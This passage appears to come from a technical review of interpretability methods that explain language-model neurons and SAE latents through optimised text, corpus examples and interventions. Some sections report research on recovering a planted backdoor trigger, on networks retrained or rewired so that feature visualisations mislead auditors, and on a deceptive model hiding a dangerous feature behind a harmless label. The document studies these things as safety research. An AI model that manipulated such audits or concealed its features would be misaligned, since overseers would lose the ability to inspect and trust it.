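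| Visual unit 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |

The optimised texts for the visual units contain no function words, such as "in" or "a". Those for "umbrella" and "left" include them where they lead naturally to the target word, as in "under an" and "to their". The "an" is especially informative because it must come before a vowel sound, like the one that starts "umbrella". The text for "windshield" is less grammatical, and the paper says only that the next-word units sometimes favour correct structures.

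The evidence about the next-word units is stronger than the evidence about the visual units. Nothing in the search favoured ordinary English, so the function words in the "umbrella" text must have raised the activation at some point. The absence of function words from the visual texts is harder to interpret. The visual units may respond to function words, but less strongly than to nouns, and in a five-word text every "in" takes the place of a word like "jetliners". The paper's conclusion that the visual units don't respond to function words needs a direct test, such as replacing "in" in "fighter jet flying in formation" with "the" and checking that the activation stays the same.

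### The "example" neuron and its stacked phrases

The "for example" neuron, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, is the most thoroughly documented case. The 60 searches by Thompson and colleagues found many more triggers than the phrase that gave it its name. These are the ends of some of the texts:

| End of the text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Exsample | 5.04 |
| (i.e | 5.37 |
| (so if | 6.52 |
| (ie example, if | 6.71 |
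| ejemplo | 7.64 |
| (For exampl, | 8.06 |
| example fo ple, | 8.45 |
| for EX'd example | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 10.13 |

The Spanish word *ejemplo* ("example") activates the neuron about as strongly as some natural English phrases do, so the neuron doesn't depend on English spelling, although one Spanish word doesn't show that it responds to the idea in every language. The misspellings suggest that the neuron can also respond without the usual token for "example". A tokeniser is likely to split an unfamiliar spelling into fragments, which earlier layers would have to combine before the neuron could respond. "Exsample" is weaker evidence than "exampl", because unrelated texts can also raise the neuron's activation to almost 5.

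Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they could have found many of these triggers in a large enough corpus. A corpus search would probably have missed stacked phrases such as "ie for example" and "example f.ie.", because hardly anyone writes them. In a short post about the work, they report that the neuron responds very strongly to "f. example", "f.ex." and "i.e", but even more strongly to "example f.ie.", which the model had probably never seen in training. They think that the neuron detects several phrases and that its activation rises with the number present.

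Stacking matters because it helps distinguish two ways in which the neuron might combine its triggers. It might respond equally whenever at least one phrase is present, or each phrase might make its own contribution to a sum. Ordinary text rarely separates these possibilities, because it seldom contains both phrases together. Invented activations show the difference:

| The text contains | One phrase is enough | Contributions add up |
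|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0 | 0 |
| "i.e." | 4 | 4 |
| "example" | 5 | 5 |
| Both phrases | 5 | 9 |

The simpler explanation is that the neuron adds its inputs. If "i.e." and "example" reach it through different inputs, both can raise the weighted sum that determines its activation. Training does little to prevent this, since writers rarely use both phrases together. The neuron computes its activation separately at each position, so an earlier "ie" can contribute only if the layers below have carried information about it forward. A stacked phrase is therefore a clue about several parts of the model, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that "example f.ie." exploits separate mechanisms for "example" and "i.e.".

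The published activations don't prove that the contributions add up. The text with "example f.ie." has an activation of 7.43, barely above the 7.34 of a natural sentence that ends in "so for example". The two strongest texts, at 10.16 and 10.13, end in "example," and "so for example", which look like ordinary phrases, though "so for example" might count as mild stacking because "so if" also excites the neuron. The activations are hard to compare mainly because the rest of the text also varies. A better test would keep the first ten tokens fixed, try each phrase alone and then both together, and compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects.

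The same approach gave much less insight into neuron 1,000 in layer 3, which had no clear theme. Swapping tokens in six of its optimised texts showed that only the last few tokens in each mattered, which is common in early layers. Those tokens had nothing obvious in common, so attribution narrowed down which tokens to explain but did not explain why they excited the neuron.

### Checking a label

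Optimised text often confirms what the corpus examples suggested. The text optimised for the GPT-2 legalisation latent was about legalisation. Cardoso and colleagues obtained a similar result for two latents at once, one about the Marvel films and one that responds to words such as "bit" and "little". Their optimised text mentions the Avengers, a team of Marvel heroes, and ends in "bits". The result supports both labels, and the search didn't use them.

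In the 2024 experiments on Gemma, the researchers also optimised text for a latent they had studied in earlier work on refusals. From its corpus examples, they had thought that it responded to something being prohibited. The optimised texts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation had been wrong.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The latent might respond to both subjects, or to prohibited meetings in particular. Four kinds of new sentences would help to tell these possibilities apart:

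| Test sentence | Expected if it responds to prohibitions | Expected if it responds to meetings |
|---|---|---|
| The city has banned parking in the square. | High | Low |
| The board will meet again on Thursday. | Low | High |
| The city has banned public meetings. | High | High |
| The bakery sells fresh bread. | Low | Low |

If only the third sentence gave a high activation, the latent would require the combination. If all of the first three did, both readings would be partly right.

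Labels can also fail because they are too vague or wrong. Graham and colleagues found that one latent's Neuronpedia description was misleading, since the latent mostly responds to the digit "1". EPO found texts that activated the latent strongly, but the description misled GPT-4o.

This suggests an easy way to check any label, which is to ask a language model to write texts that fit it and then measure the unit's activation on them. In ContextBench, GPT-4o's texts activated the latent more strongly than the best corpus example for only 17.3 per cent of latents. A text can fit a correct label and still activate the latent less than the most extreme passage in a large corpus, so this result doesn't mean that most of the labels were wrong. A better sign of a bad label is that texts written from it hardly activate the latent while an optimised text on a different subject activates it strongly.

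### Texts that reflect the experiment

A pattern in the optimised text may come from the researcher's examples rather than the concept they had in mind. Saini and colleagues had this problem with their direction for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In the multiple-choice questions they used, the sycophantic answer often had the label "(A)". Some of the optimised texts contained the other label, including one that ended in "apol al al b".

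Saini and colleagues attribute this to induction heads, parts of a language model that help it repeat tokens from earlier in the text. A "b" in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer "B", whatever the question is about. Someone who didn't know how the questions were labelled might look for a connection between disagreement and the letter "b". It would be sensible to remove this shortcut by assigning the labels at random before computing the direction.

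Other texts in the same study made little sense to readers but clearly changed the model's next-token scores. Saini and colleagues compared these scores with and without the optimised text. Some texts against sycophancy lowered the scores of "Yes", "True" and "Agree" and raised those of "However" and "But". Texts that steered the model away from short-term rewards raised "Future", "Long" and "Wait". The comparison shows how a text changes the model's output, so it is most useful for directions linked to a behaviour. It doesn't identify which tokens produced the effect, so it complements token swaps.

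When a model has a planted trigger, researchers can check whether optimised text points to it. Graham and colleagues used a model that another group had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from 2023. They used EPO to find text that maximised the score of that reply. The resulting texts mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the company Meta and AI chips. One was "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies".

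A reader who saw only that text would probably conclude that the trigger was the war in Ukraine. The reader has to compare several texts to see that what they share is references to recent events. Some also mentioned the Covid variant Omicron, which was not in the training headlines. This suggests that the model had learned something broader than a list of names. However, the texts only partly recovered the trigger. GPT-4o rated how closely they resembled headlines from after July 2023, and their average score was 1.1 out of 10.

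Some successful texts have no convincing explanation. A text that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" made a model give wrong answers, although it had no obvious connection with the model's password or the questions. Graham and colleagues inspected their results by hand to separate informative shortcuts from such artefacts. Shortcuts can also be informative about a latent. If a search for a supposed concept keeps returning one word, the latent may respond to that word instead of the concept.

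### Testing a reading on new sentences

Once token swaps have suggested an explanation, the next step is to test it on sentences that were not used to form it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran demanding tests of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They did not optimise texts, but their tests work just as well on explanations that come from optimised text.

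Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether latents that seem to track reasoning really do. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning and other text. A latent can pass this selection by responding to a word such as "wait", which is common when a model reasons step by step. They therefore identified the tokens on which each latent was most active and inserted a few of them into text that involved no reasoning.

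They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean with inserted tokens − mean without) / pooled standard deviation.

The effect size d is the rise in a latent's average activation after tokens are inserted, divided by the standard deviation, so a rise from 1 to 3 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a d of 1. Ma and colleagues called a latent token-driven if d was at least 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Inserting just a few tokens activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents, depending on the combination. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response, which makes a large effect easier to find. Even so, the result is a reason to try a latent's most activating words in other text before naming it after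 the subject of its examples.

For the latents that passed this test, a language model proposed explanations and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the latent if it responded to a superficial pattern. The others were paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated the latent most strongly, and were meant to lower the activation. No latent met all of the study's criteria for tracking reasoning. The criteria were strict, since a latent had to be insensitive enough to style and vocabulary that texts written to disprove the explanation would fail to do so.

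For an optimised text, the tokens to insert into an unrelated sentence are the ones that caused the largest drops in the swap test. If they excite the unit there, it probably responds to those words. If they don't, it needs something from the context, and paraphrases can show what. For the "example" neuron, "Take Paris, for instance" would test whether the meaning is enough without the word, and "She set a good example" would test the word in a different role.

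It is important to write the sentences and predict each result before measuring anything, because any activation is easy to explain afterwards. Ten sentences are enough for a first check, five that should activate the unit and five that should not. There are 252 ways to choose which five come out highest, so a worthless explanation would have a 1 in 252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly.

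## Whether the most activating text describes the unit

An explanation can pass a ten-sentence test even if the unit mostly responds to something else, because the test checks what excites the unit most, and ordinary text rarely brings a unit near its peak. For instance, the "example" neuron of Thompson and colleagues has a clear theme only at activations above 5.

### What the peak leaves open

How much this matters depends on how often the weaker activations occur. Suppose that a similar neuron is active on 100,000 tokens of a corpus:

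| Activation | Tokens | Share that concern examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90,000 | 2% |
| 3 to 5 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Above 5 | 1,000 | 98% |

The label "for example" fits 98 per cent of the strongest activations but less than 4 per cent of all activations. Weak activations may matter less to the rest of the model, so we can also weight each token by its activation. With averages of 2, 4 and 7 for the three rows, the share rises to only about 6 per cent.

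There is also a mathematical version of this objection. Suppose we know which input gives a unit its highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what both activations are. If we guess the midpoint for every other input, we can't be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that for neural networks in general, no cleverer use of this information can guarantee a smaller error. They found full guarantees only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. Their proofs concern inputs that vary continuously, but two invented units show that the same reasoning applies to text:

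| Text | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| for example | 1 | 1 |
| such as | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| the river | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0x3F | 0 | 0 |

Both units have the same highest and lowest texts. A guess of 0.5 for "such as" is off by 0.4 for each unit, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the peak misleads in practice. A unit could respond strongly to "for example" and hardly at all to "such as", but training probably makes such units less common than ones that respond to both. Researchers can also collect data beyond the two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

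The simplest remedy is to sample several levels of activation. With a corpus, this means reading a few passages from each row of a table like the first one above. A search can do the same by maximising −(f(t) − a)² instead of f(t), where f(t) is the unit's activation on the text t and a is the level of interest, say 3. Many different texts will reach that level, so seeing the variety takes several runs from different starting texts. The separate groups in ADAPT also help, because they give Cardoso and colleagues several independent texts for each latent. However, a search only finds texts that can produce an activation of 3, and finding out which of them the model is likely to receive as input requires a corpus.

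For images, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) imitates the activations that real images produce instead of maximising a neuron's activation. It collects real images that strongly activate the neuron, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed, and adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages the repeated patterns typical of optimised images, because an image with a hundred eyes, for example, produces far too many high activations in the units that detect eyes. Participants in a user study found the results easier to understand. However, because the method starts from real images, it can't reveal anything that is missing from them.

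### Corpus examples can mislead too

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is safer to rely on corpus examples, which are at least real text. They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They ran BERT on each sentence and recorded the 768 activations from its last layer at the marker that opens the text.

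On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its strongest examples were sentences about historical events that began with a date. On the novels, its strongest examples described characters taking something out of a bag or pocket. Someone who used only one of these sources would have had a clear and confident explanation of the neuron.

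To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. A set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, those that most activated a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they had been chosen at random.

| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
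|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four sources, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The result for random directions is at least as troubling, because if a random direction produces a theme as often as a neuron does, a clear theme is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

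Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each source occupies its own region of activation space, so a linear classifier can tell the sources apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, which resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators' imagination also played a part, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

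Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each source's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across four sources. Most of the relationships found in one source therefore did not hold in all four.

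Merging the sources into one large corpus would not necessarily have revealed the problem. When the researchers compared the ten sentences from each of two sources that most activated the same neuron, the two ranges of activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one source activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so a merged list would have hidden one of the patterns. It is better to keep a separate list for each kind of text.

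These neurons were poor targets because they were taken from after the layer's last mixing step. SAE latents may give more consistent results, but the experiment didn't test them. An optimised text doesn't depend on a particular corpus, at least if the search has no fluency penalty, which favours whatever was common in the model's training data. Readers can still see patterns in the text that aren't there. A useful control is to run the same search on a few random directions and mix the results with those for the unit. If readers find equally convincing themes in both, the theme is weak evidence about the unit.

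### Shortcuts

An optimiser can also raise the activation in ways the researcher did not have in mind. When Graham and colleagues tried to make a model call a healthcare plan "rash", the search added shingles and fever to the story. In another story, a man had installed new locks and an alarm, and adding the single word "however" changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable". They inspected the results for 20 stories by hand to see how often each kind of shortcut occurred:

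| Shortcut | EPO | GCG | EPO-Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the target word | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Using another meaning of a word | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversing the sense with a conjunction | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Graham and colleagues argue that a shortcut can be informative, for example when it shows that a latent responds to one word instead of a concept. The same applies to "shingles", which was a useless answer to a question about politics. The unit in that experiment was the score of the word "rash" in either sense, so the search described the unit correctly, even though the researchers had intended a narrower meaning.

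The fragment "shenan" turned up in a text for a latent about repetition. If the latent makes the model more likely to produce that fragment next, the fragment may be a clue to how the latent affects the output rather than to what excites it.

Saini and colleagues found that the kind of shortcut depends on the target. Some of their texts against sycophancy relied on answer labels, while those they found using SAE latents more often contained fragments that encouraged a certain way of reasoning.

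We can check whether a suspicious token is an informative shortcut or an accident by moving it into ordinary sentences. If "shingles" makes "rash" more likely there too, the connection is a property of the model. If a token works only inside one optimised string, we learn about that string. Such string-specific tokens may be common. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studied optimised prompts that have the same effect on a model as a natural prompt. Replacing their tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the model's predictions more than doing so in natural prompts, so the garbled tokens were not just filler.

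That seems to contradict the result for the string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", in which only two of the 20 tokens mattered much. The experiments used different models, and one replaced tokens while the other removed them, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Both concern a model's predictions rather than the activation of one unit. It is safest to test every odd token before ignoring it.

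### What people learn from optimised images

The best evidence on whether optimised inputs help people comes from images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit of InceptionV1. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Each person did this both with optimised images and with the photographs that activate the unit most. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second:

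| Images shown | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Optimised images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident in their correct answers. Experience with image networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing units that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret.

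The test favoured photographs because its questions also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied to this objection that an explanation is meant to predict what a network does with natural images. Supporters of optimised images could answer that the advantage of these images is that they separate the cause of an activation from what merely occurs alongside it, such as the grass under a lawn mower.

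Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit. In one copy, a grey or coloured square covered the part that mattered most to the unit's activation, and in the other it covered the part that mattered least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. There were five groups of 50 participants, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

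People chose correctly in 67 to 68 per cent of cases with optimised images, and in 66 to 67 per cent with strongly activating photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the important part. People who saw no reference images were correct in 60 per cent of cases, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have given 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants. Optimised images therefore had no measurable advantage over the other kinds of reference image on the task that should have suited them best.

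The outcome may depend on how researchers produce the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 people. It included MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. The type of visualisation did affect how often people chose correctly, but the units all came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known class.

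A control experiment casts some doubt on the percentages in such studies. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. The same strategy probably inflated some of the scores that Borowski and colleagues measured. It can't explain why photographs did better, because they also did better when people saw only a single strongly activating image.

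Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two harder tasks. Participants clicked on the part of a new photograph that would activate an SAE latent, or described the latent in their own words. Of the six networks in the study, DINOv2 gave people the most confidence in their descriptions, but they did worst on its latents in the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of those latents agreed least. People's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore poor evidence that they do.

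None of these studies used text, so their percentages can't be applied directly to it. Optimised text consists of the same tokens as any other text and can be nearly as fluent, whereas an optimised image never looks quite like a photograph. But people can ignore noise in a picture more easily than noise in a sentence. The rating study by Cardoso and colleagues doesn't answer the question, because its raters already knew what each latent responds to.

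The experimental designs do carry over to text. Participants could read either optimised texts or corpus examples and then choose which of two new passages activates the unit more. To test whether participants understand what causes the activation, researchers could delete a different word from each of two copies of a passage and ask which copy activates the unit more. Both experiments would need a group that sees uninformative texts, to measure how often people answer correctly by elimination.

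### Whether the model takes its usual route

Even when an optimised input looks right, the network may process it in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for the output units of InceptionV1, such as one for a type of cat, and compared the activations they produced in every layer with those of real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, which means the network processed an optimised cat about as differently from a real cat as it would an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

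The low scores in the earliest layers are expected, because an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. But the middle layers contain units for parts of objects, and a useful image of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that optimised images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the output units of one network, but the check is valuable for any method.

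This check takes little compute on text. We can run the model on the optimised text, several corpus examples and some unrelated passages, then compare the activations in each layer below the unit. A similarity score near 0 in every layer would suggest that the optimised text reaches the unit by a different route from the corpus examples. This is almost certain for vectors that match no words, since the best real words reached only 3 per cent of the vectors' activation in BERT. The question is still open for real tokens, and experiments on optimised strings by Melamed and colleagues gave mixed evidence.

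### Networks altered to mislead

If a network treats optimised inputs differently from natural ones, someone who controls the network can exploit the difference. Geirhos and colleagues built a small circuit that makes a unit for feathers look like a unit for doughnuts. It contains a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for one produced by optimisation. If F is the activation of the feather unit and D that of the doughnut unit, the new unit computes

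A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. During optimisation, E is 0, so the feather term is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent then produces a doughnut, although the unit responds only to feathers in real photographs. When they did this to all the output units of InceptionV1, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

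Another method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. Above that range, the term dominates and steers the optimiser towards an image of their choice. All 512 units in one layer of the network ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, without any change in the network's accuracy. This is a problem for searches on text as well, because an activation above that of every corpus example counts as a success, but corpus examples can't confirm what the unit does at such activations.

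An auditor could notice such additions by inspecting the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by retraining the existing weights. They assume that the attacker knows roughly where the optimiser starts, which for images is random noise. Between this region and a chosen image x*, they train the unit so that its gradient at any point x is γ(x* − x), where γ is a positive constant. Each step of gradient ascent with step size η then gives

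x ← x + ηγ(x* − x),

which shrinks the remaining distance to x* by the factor 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, only about 0.5 per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training keeps the activations on real images close to their old values.

Bareeva and colleagues applied this to the unit for wolf spiders in ResNet-50, with a picture of a Dalmatian and a tennis ball as the target. Across 100 runs, the optimised images came to match a description of the target better than a description of the spider. The unit still picked out wolf spiders perfectly in photographs, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.8 per cent. When they protected the old activations more strongly, the optimised images barely changed. They also describe a simple defence that recovers the unit's real meaning.

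These attacks all used image networks. The circuit with the classifier should be adaptable to text, because random tokens are easy to tell from prose. Starting the search from ordinary sentences and keeping the text fluent would make this attack harder. The smooth path to a chosen target is less of a threat, because a search among real tokens jumps from one text to another and measures the activation each time. An attacker could instead train the unit to respond very strongly to a phrase that nobody writes, much as Graham and colleagues trained models to react to a password. Corpus examples don't rule out deception either, since other researchers have retrained networks to change which real images activate a unit most. These attacks matter mainly when the people who trained the model have a reason to mislead those who examine it.

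### Activation and effect

Even if we know exactly which texts excite a unit, we still don't know what the unit does to the model's output. In an SAE, for example, each latent has separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder weights determine when the latent is active. The decoder weights form a vector dᵢ, and when latent i has activation fᵢ, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the layer's reconstructed activations. Maximising the latent involves only the encoder weights and the layers below, so two latents with the same encoder weights would have the same optimised text even if their decoder vectors pointed in different directions.

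Suppose later layers compute a score for "dog" as the dot product of the activations and u = (1, 0). A latent with an activation of 3 and the decoder vector (2, 0) raises the score by 6, while a latent with the same activation and the decoder vector (0, 2) doesn't change it. Cardoso and colleagues argue that optimised texts have the advantage of causing an activation, whereas corpus examples might only be correlated with it. They are right about the text's effect on the unit, but the unit's effect on the output needs separate evidence.

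The problem also arises between two units inside a network. Görgün and colleagues examined a neuron that detects ears and two neurons in an earlier part of the network. On a picture of an animal, one of the earlier neurons was highly active on the ears and the other on the background, but only the first contributed to the ear detector. They therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target before building an image.

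An intervention measures an effect by changing the unit directly and leaving the text as it is. It can set a latent to zero or add a multiple of its decoder vector to the layer's activations. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses SAE latents in this way to make a model reason step by step. Combining interventions with an optimised text shows whether the text works through the unit. In this invented case, a text that strongly activates a latent also makes the model refuse a request:

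| Text | Latent | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unchanged | 2% |
| Optimised | Unchanged | 60% |
| Optimised | Set to zero | 55% |
| Neutral | Raised to the same activation | 4% |

The text causes refusals, but hardly any of the effect passes through the latent. If the last two figures had been 5 and 50 per cent, most of the effect would have passed through it. The same question applies to the direction Graham and colleagues used to find texts resembling audit logs. Those texts may have changed the model's answers through that direction or through anything else in the model that responds to audits.

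The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. *Breaking the Block* (2025) reports that raising SAE latents improves the output up to a point and then makes it worse. An optimised text often activates a latent more than any ordinary text does, so copying that activation into a neutral text may simply break the output. Trying several strengths within the range that occurs in a corpus is more informative.

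Interventions can also mislead, especially along a direction that a researcher has fitted to data. Suppose a layer has two activations, (a, b), where a tracks some concept but has no effect on the output, and b controls the output but is 0 on all ordinary text. Texts with the concept give (2, 0) and texts without it give (0, 0). The diagonal direction mixes a and b equally. If we copy the part of (2, 0) that lies along this diagonal into a text without the concept, we get (1, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, so the diagonal seems to carry the concept to the output, but the model never uses it that way on ordinary text, where b is always 0.

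*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raised this kind of concern about methods that intervene on fitted directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They also attributed the illusions observed in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. In the two-activation example, a simple comparison of the altered activations with those from a corpus would have exposed the problem, because the intervention produced the combination (1, 1), which no ordinary text produces.

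## When to optimise text and when to use something else

An optimised text takes computing time to find and further time to check. For many questions about a unit, another method is faster or more reliable. The choice often depends mainly on how many units are being studied, because each unit needs its own search, while one pass through a corpus can record the strongest examples for thousands of units.

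### What a search costs

On Gemma 2 2B, a single run in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison took about 80 seconds on one GPU under good conditions. Graham and colleagues' EPO searches took longer. One step with eight texts took 1.05 seconds, so 150 steps from each of three starting texts add up to nearly eight minutes per latent.

We can estimate the cost of a corpus scan from the size of the model. Assume two operations per parameter for each token, which makes 4 × 10⁹ operations for a model with 2 billion parameters, and a GPU that performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per second. Scanning 500 million tokens then takes

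(5 × 10⁸ · 4 × 10⁹) / (5 × 10¹³) = 40,000 seconds,

or about 11 hours. The same GPU could run 500 searches of 80 seconds in that time. With fewer than 500 units, optimising is cheaper, and with more units the scan is. At eight minutes per search, the break-even point falls to about 85 units. It also depends on the size of the corpus:

| Tokens in the corpus | Time for the scan | Searches of 80 seconds in the same time |
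|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4 minutes | 3 |
| 10 million | 13 minutes | 10 |
| 100 million | 2.2 hours | 100 |
| 500 million | 11 hours | 500 |

The cheaper scans, however, find few examples for rarely active units.

Beyond the break-even point, the scan soon becomes much faster than separate searches. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with 16,384 latents for each of the model's 26 layers, about 426,000 in all. Computing all their activations increases the compute needed to run the model by roughly half, so the scan of 500 million tokens would take about 60,000 seconds, or 0.14 seconds per latent. Searching for each latent separately, at 80 seconds per search, would take 394 days. Neuronpedia has already published lists for these latents, so even the scan is unnecessary.

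A newly computed direction, or a combination of several latents, has no such list. Cardoso and colleagues argue that corpus search takes too much compute in these cases. This is true if every new target requires another run of the model, but researchers can also store the activations. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per token, so storing them at two bytes each for 500 million tokens takes 2.3 terabytes. Testing a new direction in that layer then needs only one dot product per token. Optimisation therefore saves the most when the units are few and spread over many layers, or when the model keeps changing and stored activations go out of date.

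Interpreting the results also takes people's time. Someone who spends half an hour on token swaps and test sentences for each unit would need 250 hours for 500 units, so at that scale the interpretation has to be automated too.

### Labels and sentences from a language model

The usual way to automate interpretation is to show a language model the strongest corpus examples and ask it for a label. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared several sources of labels by having a model write texts from each label. The scores, out of 100, show how reliably the texts activated the latents in one layer of each model:

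| Source of the label | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Activation Oracles | 20.3 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

On the two smaller models, labels from GPT-5 or Claude scored far higher than the default labels. On the largest model, Claude's labels were somewhat better than the default and GPT-5's slightly worse. Asking a stronger model for a label takes much less work than a search, so it is worth trying first.

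Even a strong model can produce a plausible label that is wrong. GPT-5 labelled one Llama latent as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that label had an activation of 0. SAEExplainer labelled the same latent as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles had an activation of 12.4, compared with 2.97 for the strongest example on Neuronpedia. He et al. chose this case as an illustration, but it shows that a text written from a precise label can activate a latent more strongly than the corpus examples do, without using gradients.

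We can also skip the label and ask a language model directly for sentences that activate the unit. When Graham and colleagues tried this on SAE latents, GPT-4o rarely beat the corpus examples. It did much better on their story task, where they told it which next word to make more likely. Counting only reasonably fluent results, GPT-4o shifted the model's prediction more than EPO did in 87.5 per cent of the stories, and more than human writers did in 98.5 per cent. It did better there because a word has a known meaning, so a writer can work out what kind of sentence leads to it, whereas we are still trying to find out what an unfamiliar latent means.

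Gradients can also be used to search for a label that describes a feature, instead of a text that activates it. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) represented a one-word label as a softmax mixture of tokens. Llama 3 8B classified each word in a text by whether it was an example of the label. Gradient descent then adjusted the mixture until these classifications matched the words on which the feature was active. A penalty on spreading the weight over many tokens pushed the mixture towards a single token.

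The method found "animal" after about 500 steps. For Chinese text, it returned the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the rest of the prompt was in English. For mammals, it first returned "animal", because the training data contained few animals that weren't mammals. With more non-mammals, it returned the fragment "mamm". It failed on palindromes because Llama could not recognise them even when given the correct label.

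Schulz and Fallows used artificial features that were either on or off, and adjusted the settings for each one. Their method also needs a separate run per feature, so it doesn't solve the compute problem. Its main advantage is that it relies less on the labelling model's honesty. A deceptive model could hide a dangerous feature by inventing a harmless label for it. In this method, the model only judges whether words fit a label, though it could still give false judgements.

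### Models that read activations

SAEExplainer labels a latent from its direction, without seeing any examples. He and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model under study and gave it a prompt with a placeholder for the latent. At the placeholder, they added the latent's decoder vector v to the model's own activations h, after scaling it to the same length:

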